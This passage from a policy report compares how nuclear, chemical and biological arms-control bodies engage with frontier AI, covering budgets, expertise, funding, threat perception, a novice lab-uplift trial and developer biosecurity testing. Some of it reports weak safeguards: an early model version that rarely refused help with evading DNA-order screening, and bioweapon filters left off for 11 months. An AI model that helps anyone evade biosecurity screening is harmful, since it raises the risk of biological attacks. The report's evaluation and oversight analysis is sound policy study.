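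The nuclear cases have one strong rating for expert study and one for contact with developers, but the two ratings reflect the work of different people. The strategists who wrote about early warning did not help Anthropic build its classifier, and the NNSA staff who did help had no visible part in the General Assembly's resolution. The OPCW is the only case with two strong ratings, both for work by the same advisory board and its working group, but neither it nor any other case has a strong rating for official text.

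### Staff and budgets

Resources do not explain the differences, because the IAEA has a much larger budget than the OPCW but no clear lead in engaging with frontier AI. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. The OPCW (2025) approved €82.9 million for the same year, less than a fifth as much. Each spends about two fifths of its budget on verification.

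| | IAEA | OPCW | BWC's ISU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 180 | 193 | 189 |
| Regular budget, 2026 | €442.1 million | €82.9 million | No agency budget: members pay for a small office and their meetings |
| Verification, 2026 | €171.4 million | €33.2 million | Nothing |
| Staff | Roughly 2,500 | About 500 in 2018 | A handful |
| Science advice | Standing groups that advise the Director General | Scientific Advisory Board and temporary groups | None |

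The OPCW's staff figure comes from UN News, which contrasted it with the BWC's "handful of administrators".

Neither agency is as comfortable as these totals suggest. The IAEA's members kept its budget at the 2025 level in cash, and so dropped an increase of 3.8 per cent a year that would have covered rising prices. Over the two years the lost money adds up to

442.1 × 0.038 + 442.1 × (1.038² − 1) ≈ 17 + 34 = €51 million.

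In May 2026 the G-77 and China (2026), a large group of developing countries, pointed out that the 2027 update again left out the price adjustment. The European Union's statement the following month, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), repeated the Agency head's warning that the Agency could pay for operations only until mid-August. More than half of the Agency's members had not paid their contributions.

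The OPCW's members raised its budget significantly for 2024 and 2025, after inflation had eroded it for more than a decade, according to the OPCW (2025). But by November 2025, 32 members were in arrears, and the organisation was relying on a reserve fund to cover cash shortfalls.

An institution's size predicts very little about its engagement with AI. The richest of the three bodies plays almost no part in the debate about nuclear command. The OPCW ran the most systematic official study of AI, but the European Union and the United States helped to pay for it, so the study did not depend entirely on the regular budget.

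Lack of resources explains the BWC's position better. Fluegel calls the convention "heavily under-resourced" beside its nuclear and chemical counterparts, and the few administrators in its Implementation Support Unit could hardly run a year-long study while also servicing every meeting. With twice the staff, the unit could have organised more briefings, but it could not have set up a counterpart to the OPCW's working group, because it has no authority to create a scientific panel on its own initiative.

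### The nuclear agency's own use of AI

The IAEA does use AI, and the OPCW sought its advice. Paul Schneeweiss of the IAEA spoke at the working group's third meeting, and the group's report describes in some detail how the Agency's safeguards department, which checks civilian nuclear material, handles AI.

The department's tools for processing states' reports make no corrections, and people make every decision that matters for verification. The group then proposed the same rules for the OPCW. A confidence score helps the department's staff find and investigate discrepancies. The department's chatbot can translate, transcribe and summarise documents.

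The working group concluded from the IAEA's experience that an agency should set up quality checks before it relies on such a system. Staff would test the software on documents whose contents they already knew, and set an error rate above which they had to review its work. The IAEA has its own data scientists and software engineers, and it involves specialists in verification policy and information security when it writes the rules for using AI.

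This work gives an arms-control institution experience with language models, though probably not frontier models. The department keeps its tools offline to protect what states have told it, while developers usually keep their most capable models on their own servers. An agency that needs this much secrecy will therefore tend to use models it can install itself, and will learn less about the newest models than a customer who can use them online.

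For civilian nuclear power, the Agency has published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which the working group cites in its advice on training staff. AI in a power station raises some of the same questions as AI in a warning system, such as whether an operator can recognise a bad recommendation in time. One advantage in a power station is that engineers can test the software on data from years of normal operation.

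None of this work covers NC3. The Agency's budget funds six programmes: nuclear power, nuclear techniques in fields such as medicine and farming, safety and security, verification, administration, and technical cooperation. A command network contains no civilian nuclear material for inspectors to measure, and it belongs to the armed forces of a nuclear-armed state. The Agency's head can convene experts on AI in safeguards but has no mandate to set standards for early-warning software, and the nuclear-armed states would be very unlikely to grant one.

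The nuclear field's strongest institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), does not handle the field's most prominent AI problem, which is human control of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. Diplomats have argued for years over what that control would mean in practice. IAEA inspectors have a written answer for their own work, but they have far more time to decide and far less is at stake.

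### Whether a permanent organisation speeds things up

Arias announced the OPCW's working group on AI on 9 July 2024, about six weeks after his advisory board recommended it. The group reported on 3 March 2026, just under 20 months later. BWC members decided in December 2022 to develop a science mechanism and still had none nearly four years later. These dates suggest that an arms-control community engages faster if its treaty has a permanent organisation with a head who can act alone.

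Part of the difference comes from how much time each group has to meet. The OPCW's experts held three full meetings in 2025 and met by video every two weeks from March to November, and some of them met again in December to write the report. The BWC's negotiators have a fixed number of meeting days. Under its mandate, the BWC Working Group spent two days in March 2023 on organisational questions and did not start on substance until August, eight months after member states had created it. It then had 15 days a year. The annual meeting of member states adds three more, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

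Science was also only one of the Working Group's seven topics. An equal share of its 60 days would have been

60 ÷ 7 ≈ 8.6 days

over four years. The December 2025 session closed without a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records.

The comparison is still unfair to the BWC, because the two groups were doing different jobs. Arias used an advisory board that the CWC's negotiators had written into the treaty decades earlier. BWC members are now trying to create such a board, and any of 189 governments can object. Comparing one study with another would be fairer. The InterAcademy Partnership, with no treaty organisation behind it, took less than four months to get from its first online meeting on AI to the end of its workshop in Trieste, so a quick study does not require a secretariat. Unlike the scientists in Trieste, the OPCW's group had a recipient with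 a duty to deal with its advice.

The OPCW's structure explains why it moved quickly once Arias had decided to act, but not why he decided in 2024 and nobody did in 2018. Its board recommended in 2018 that it keep assessing AI, but it did not hold a workshop on the subject until 2022. The Director-General could have set up a working group at any time in those years.

The head of the OPCW can order a study, but member states must approve the money to act on it. In March 2026 the working group advised the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers. Member states had already approved the organisation's posts and budget for 2026 and 2027 the previous November. They could still revise the 2027 figures, and CBW Events lists a decision on a draft 2027 budget among the Executive Council's documents from October 2026, but it is unclear whether that draft included any AI posts. The secretariat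 has continued with work that needs less approval, and on 1 October it announced an activity with China on the responsible use of AI in chemical safety and security.

The institutional explanation fits the NPT less well. The treaty has no secretariat of its own and, as the explanation would predict, no standing advisory process. But RAND, SIPRI and others had supplied the analysis that a secretariat might have commissioned, and the first draft of the 2026 outcome document did include wording on human control. That wording was removed after Russia called it unnecessary. A director-general with a scientific board could have given delegates a better paper on the subject, but could not have made Russia accept the wording.

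Voting rules explain more about official text than the secretariats do. Mexico's resolution passed in the General Assembly because a majority was enough there, while similar wording failed in a forum that requires consensus. But voting rules don't explain everything. The OPCW's members can decide by a two-thirds majority, yet they have apparently not used that power to adopt anything on how frontier models might help someone carry out a poisoning. Majority voting can produce an official text only if a government proposes one, as Mexico did in New York.

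The institutional explanation therefore fits the OPCW and the BWC negotiations well and the NPT in part, but not the nuclear strategists or NNSA. The strategists did not need a treaty body, and NNSA works for a single government, which is probably one reason its staff could spend a year testing Claude without other governments' consent.

### What the experts know

Nuclear strategists worked alongside technical experts, an advantage they owed to their research institutes rather than to any treaty body. The institutes that developed nuclear strategy during the Cold War also employed mathematicians, engineers and some of the first people to use computers for research, so when RAND wanted to discuss AI and deterrence in 2017, it could start with its own staff.

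Strategists were also familiar with wargames and models of escalation, which probably helps explain why so much of the nuclear work on frontier AI consists of simulated crises. A researcher who already has a scenario, a list of possible moves and a theory of escalation can fairly easily replace the human players with language models. Weapons laboratories have a similar tradition, and League and Dawson's experiment came from one of these laboratories.

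This background is much less useful for deciding whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a bomb. Anthropic got the knowledge to make that judgment from NNSA, whose work on the classifier had little to do with the strategists' long interest in computing. The nuclear field is better understood as having two kinds of expertise, which have led to two separate kinds of engagement.

The OPCW had plenty of chemists but few AI specialists, so it recruited from outside. Eight of the working group's 15 members came from universities and one from a military academy. Three worked for companies: Google DeepMind, Accenture and Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning chemical syntheses. The other three came from the Austrian army, a Chinese research academy for information technology, and CAS, an American organisation that compiles chemical data.

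Arias had asked for people with expertise in AI, "especially in the context of the chemical sciences". The group had that expertise, and the report is strongest on that subject. People who use AI to predict reactions naturally ask how it changes chemistry. Measuring how much a frontier model helps a novice is a different skill, which specialists have developed mainly at frontier developers and government testing institutes, and only one member of the group came from either.

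The group wrote that the OPCW secretariat lacks people who understand data science, software engineering and AI governance, and needs them if it is to be "an informed user and evaluator" of these tools. It did not want AI specialists to replace the chemists, who are better at noticing when a program's answer is scientifically implausible. It proposed teaching all staff the basics. About five to ten existing experts, or 1 to 2 per cent of the roughly 500 staff, would take advanced training in overseeing AI and then act as a link between the chemists and the AI specialists.

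The BWC's field has plenty of experts. Scientists from many countries attended the exercise in Trieste, and UNIDIR has had no difficulty finding speakers. But most of these experts are not present when governments negotiate. CBW Events reports that on 19 August 2026 five informal groups were working in parallel, on subjects from sanctions to science. Several delegations had only one person available for most of the time, and that person could follow only one of the five discussions at once.

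Thirty-three experts from developing countries attended the five-day August session through the ISU's sponsorship programme, though it is unclear how many of them knew anything about AI.

The talks may not have given such experts, whether virologists or AI engineers, much to do in any case. Earlier sessions had discussed the purpose of science advice, but by August delegates were mostly arguing about legal wording, which was necessary work but needed little scientific or technical expertise. At one point they had to work out whether "biannually" in a 2011 document meant twice a year or every two years, which they settled by checking the other five official languages, none of which had the same ambiguity.

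Differences in expertise explain which subjects people chose better than they explain whether governments acted. They help explain why the strategists were interested in crises, why NNSA was valuable to Anthropic and why the OPCW emphasized chemical software. They do not explain what happened in the NPT, where the states that knew most about nuclear command were the least willing to accept a rule about it. They only partly explain what happened in the BWC. A better-staffed delegation would follow the science more easily, but the remaining disputes over consensus and sanctions do not come from ignorance of AI.

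### Who paid

Much expert study depends on grants, but trends in private funding do not explain the nuclear field's engagement with AI. The MacArthur Foundation, for years among the largest private funders of American work on nuclear policy, decided in the early 2020s to stop funding it. Meanwhile, donors concerned about global catastrophes, such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), were putting large sums into AI safety and biosecurity.

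Most of the nuclear work on frontier models came after that, in 2024 or later. If grants decided who engaged with AI, nuclear work on the subject should have faded instead, and the BWC should have benefited. The table lists six activities whose funder is known and shows what kinds of funder paid for what. It is incomplete, and the amounts certainly differed greatly.

| Activity | Who paid or helped to pay | Part of a treaty body's work? |
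|---|---|---|
| SIPRI's regional workshops and reports, 2018–20 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | No |
| Bajema and Zarka's guide for diplomats, 2025 | US Defense Threat Reduction Agency | No |
| Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, 2026 | Future of Life Institute | No |
| OPCW working group on AI, 2025 | European Union and United States | Yes |
| OPCW AI Research Challenge | United Kingdom | Yes |
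| Sponsored experts at the BWC, August 2026 | Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union | Yes |

The private money went to research institutes and policy organisations, while governments and the European Union paid for the work inside treaty bodies. The Federation's roundtable suggests one reason nuclear work on AI has survived the loss of a major donor. An organisation worried about AI paid for nuclear experts to discuss it, so some of the new money has reached the nuclear field through that organisation.

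Biology specialists have taken much of their work on AI outside the Geneva negotiations, to places where a decision seemed more likely. They test models, advise on laws and campaign for the screening of DNA orders. NTI and the science academies hold events in Geneva, but alongside the negotiations. Working outside the negotiations is a sensible use of money for a donor who wants results. A grant can produce a good study or a draft law within a year or two, but it can't resolve a disagreement between Iran and the United States over a paragraph about sanctions.

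Money therefore helps to explain the strategists' output and the large number of events around the BWC. It explains little about NNSA, which is a government agency, and even less about the NPT, where the obstacle was Russia's lack of consent. It partly explains the OPCW's engagement. Contributions from outside the regular budget helped the working group do its job, but Arias had to decide to create the group before anyone could fund it.

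The BWC's sponsorship programme is one place where a little money could still make a difference. The governments that fund it could reserve a few places for people who have tested AI models. A country with one diplomat in Geneva would then have someone to ask about a paragraph on science advice, even when the diplomat was in a meeting on sanctions.

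## How threat perception explains the differences

Institutions and expertise help explain who could act on AI, but only partly explain why the three communities worried about different dangers. The weapons' legal status also matters, because only the NPT accepts that any state has them.

### Dangers a government can admit to

A government with nuclear weapons has warning networks, commanders and launch procedures, and it can discuss how AI might affect them without admitting to anything illegal. It can fund studies, let retired generals publish their concerns and promise to keep humans in control. Biden and Xi could make their joint statement because both openly command nuclear forces.

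A president who made the same statement about nerve agents, promising human control over any decision to use sarin, would be admitting to a violation of the CWC. No state may lawfully keep a chemical or biological arsenal, so diplomats have none to discuss automating. In The Hague and Geneva, they mostly talk about AI as something that a terrorist or a dishonest government might misuse, or as a tool for catching them.

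This argument fits the nuclear strategists best, because they wrote largely about the arsenals of their own and rival governments. It only partly fits the diplomacy on nuclear command. The nuclear-armed states had arsenals they could make promises about, but they also had an interest in protecting those arsenals, and none of them voted for Mexico's resolution.

Nuclear experts' work on frontier models covers two kinds of threat, which makes it look like an exception. The simulated crises concern a government's own decisions, while Anthropic's classifier concerns a stranger who wants a bomb, the kind of threat chemists and biologists usually have in mind when they think about AI. The NPT's different rules for members with and without nuclear weapons explain this difference. People seem to see AI as a danger within the system when their own government has the weapon, and as a danger from outsiders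 when their concern is who must not get it.

The OPCW's report and the proposals to the BWC also fit this argument, since both concentrate on misuse and verification. But the chemical and biological weapons treaties both ban their weapons completely, so the argument cannot explain why the OPCW finished a study while BWC members were still designing an advisory body. The OPCW's permanent institutions are a much better explanation.

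A ban also makes real cases hard to discuss. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked a scientist who wanted Claude's help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project aimed to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, the scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to vaccines. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reported that the company named neither the institution nor the country. BWC members can consult each other about a suspected violation, but they can do very little if they don't know which country is involved, though Anthropic may have told a government privately.

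### Why AI developers worry about biology

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers three categories of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), none of which is nuclear.

Chemical risks share a category with biological ones but get much less attention. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life scientists, lists eight tests under the biological and chemical heading. At least six are plainly about biology, including one on fixing failed virology experiments, and none of the eight titles mentions chemical weapons.

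AI developers pay the most attention to biological weapons, even though the treaty banning them has no inspectors or scientific board, because developers start from what a customer could do with their product. A customer can't connect a chatbot to a nuclear early-warning network. Somebody who wants a nuclear bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and well guarded. A chemical attacker needs enough poison for every victim, and buying the ingredients may attract attention.

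Pathogens can multiply, and some spread from person to person, which Fakti gives as one reason their effects are so hard to predict. These traits might also mean that a biological attacker needs less material and depends more on knowledge and skill, and a language model can supply at least the knowledge. The BWC's weakness may add to the developers' concern, because no international inspector is likely to stop an attacker whom a company's safeguards have missed.

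AI companies are in a similar position to the nuclear-armed states. They lawfully own the thing that might do harm, so they can test it, change it and make promises about it. The argument about lawful arsenals is probably an example of a broader tendency for organisations to talk about the dangers they control. A similar problem arises, because the company that promises to respect a safety threshold usually also decides whether its model has crossed it.

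AI developers have found it easier to partner with governments than with treaty bodies. In 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. Google DeepMind will also work with the lab. One of the lab's two aims is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

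### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

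In the core sequence of tasks, participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless laboratory virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. The developers' safety classifiers were switched off, so the chatbots could answer more freely than for an ordinary customer.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
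| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core sequence | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Rate that the researchers assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

Almost everybody failed, with or without AI, and the experts had been far too optimistic about both groups. But nine successes in total are too few to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

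To get more out of the data, they combined all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. The model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with AI being slightly harmful, useless or quite helpful. For the core sequence alone, the top of the range was 2.35. Applying that to the internet group's success rate gives

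6.6% × 2.35 ≈ 15.5%,

or about 15 novices in 100, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.

The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though this rarely led to a finished virus. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results give some confidence that mid-2025 models had no large effect. That conclusion seems fair. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, though Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over its design.

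### What the transcripts add

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the chatbots' bad advice contributed to the failures, along with the more obvious problem that a chatbot cannot teach manual skills. RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that tests AI models, conducted the analysis jointly.

The reanalysis examined the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right pieces from a bank of 17. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they often used these in the laboratory. Only 29 had used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the practical part was therefore 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56).

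Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is an optimistic estimate of what better AI could do, because the people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

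### Why the trial cannot settle the question for later models

Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 for most of the trial, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has since said Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work. Diplomats can therefore learn little from a weak result with Opus 4 about the models people were using by late 2026. People may also have become better at using chatbots since the trial.

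Still, better test scores do not necessarily mean that novices will do better in the laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet the novices who could use it in the trial gained little. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so their effect on novices in a laboratory is unknown.

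For now, the main evidence on newer models comes from tests that developers run or commission. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical abilities, one level below the top rating, "Critical", which the model reached in cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside tester SecureBio, describes mixed changes since earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. It also reports that an early version, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening, and that OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

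How a company scores a test can decide the result. GPT-Rosalind-6 is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer biology questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, just under the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, in case safety training was suppressing correct answers, and the score rose to 85 per cent. The precaution is sensible, but a diplomat who saw only one of the two scores could easily misunderstand it.

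Anthropic also tests how much a model helps experts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had up to 16 hours to work on scientific problems with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, but none of the reports scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

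Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that it is unclear what score would have changed the decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also revised the threshold earlier in the year.

A low-risk rating also assumes that safeguards are working. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap in filtering lasted 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Anthropic deserves credit for such disclosures, but they give governments good reason not to rely entirely on developers' assurances.

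Most governments have no way to check these assurances. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which good evidence may arrive too late to act on. This problem is particularly bad for BWC members, because their review conferences are about five years apart and the main trial was out of date within months.

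### How much laboratory skill matters

Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, is among those who doubt that information alone is enough to make a virus. He says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that it takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. A scientist also has to work out why an experiment failed and what to change. Specialists call such know-how "tacit knowledge" because it is hard to write down.

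Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Learning to use a pipette without a supervisor takes weeks, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure can take years. They argue that the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only the basic skills.

The trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the participants without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about 6 per cent of all participants completed the core sequence, despite having up to 156 hours in the laboratory. The most important claim in Jia and colleagues' argument, about the simplest route to a weapon, is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the details that would prove it could help an attacker.

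### Why chemists are less alarmed

Many chemical weapons specialists think known poisons, their ingredients and the difficulty of producing them still matter more than AI. Someone who wants to use a known poison, rather than a new molecule like those in Urbina's demonstration, still has to obtain the ingredients, make enough of the poison and survive the process. Controls on ingredients and equipment address those steps directly.

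Chemical arms-control experts also have real attacks to worry about. Sarin killed people in Syria's civil war, and in late 2026 Britain was still accusing Russia of using chemical weapons. There is no recent record of states using biological weapons on that scale, so more of the discussion about them concerns hypothetical dangers.

However, AI and automated laboratories may reduce the skill that production requires. The OPCW's working group took this possibility seriously, though it chose not to speculate about the distant future. It also noted that people might misuse AI by accident, for example by trusting its output without understanding it.

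OpenAI is already studying a biological version of this problem. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulated test of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself. The tasks included changing the DNA of three harmless organisms. Real laboratory work is much messier than a simulation, but if machines could do it reliably, the poor laboratory skills of novices like those in the 2025 trial would no longer offer much protection.

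The chemists' view is more convincing for now, because the OPCW's own experts disagreed about whether remote laboratories and planning software were reliable enough. It would become much weaker if a customer could order a dangerous synthesis from a laboratory that did not check what it was making.

### Memory, export controls and current crises

Nuclear fears may also get more attention because people are used to them. Films have shown computers starting nuclear wars for decades, and Petrov's false alarm is a true story that anyone can understand. This familiarity probably helped strategists find an audience before AI could do very much. But it did not get human control into an NPT document, and AI developers know the same stories and still devote far more of their testing to biology. The public also remembers poison gas well, yet chemical weapons have not become prominent in debates about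 AI as a result.

Some governments may instead distrust talk about AI risks because they expect it to justify new export controls. The dispute over Article X of the BWC gives them a reason to expect this. AI companies now also decide who can get a sensitive technology. According to Infobae, OpenAI supplies GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations, which must show a legitimate scientific purpose and control who uses the model. Anthropic blocked some biological research without being sure it was for weapons.

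Both policies are reasonable precautions, but a scientist in a poorer country could see them as an American company deciding who may do advanced biology. This suspicion may help explain why meetings such as the OPCW's conference in Rabat emphasised sharing the benefits of AI so heavily. The evidence is circumstantial, because the recorded quarrels in the BWC are about sanctions and export licences in general. The suspicion also does little to explain the nuclear case, where the states that resisted rules on AI were protecting their own freedom of action.

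Current crises better explain some of the silence on AI. Delegates dealing with Russia's use of chemical weapons or attacks on Iranian nuclear sites have less time for a danger that may not arrive. But the NPT draft had lost its wording on human control before the dispute over Iran prevented consensus, and the OPCW's scientists finished their report on AI while the accusations against Russia continued. Crises take up more of ministers' and diplomats' time than scientists', so they explain the lack of official text better than the lack of research.

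Governments can also worry about AI during a crisis. Fakti reports that Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, has warned that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons, particularly in the hands of non-state groups. His service has to look for such groups whether or not the BWC is making progress, while a diplomat in Geneva can raise the subject only in the few weeks a year when delegates meet.
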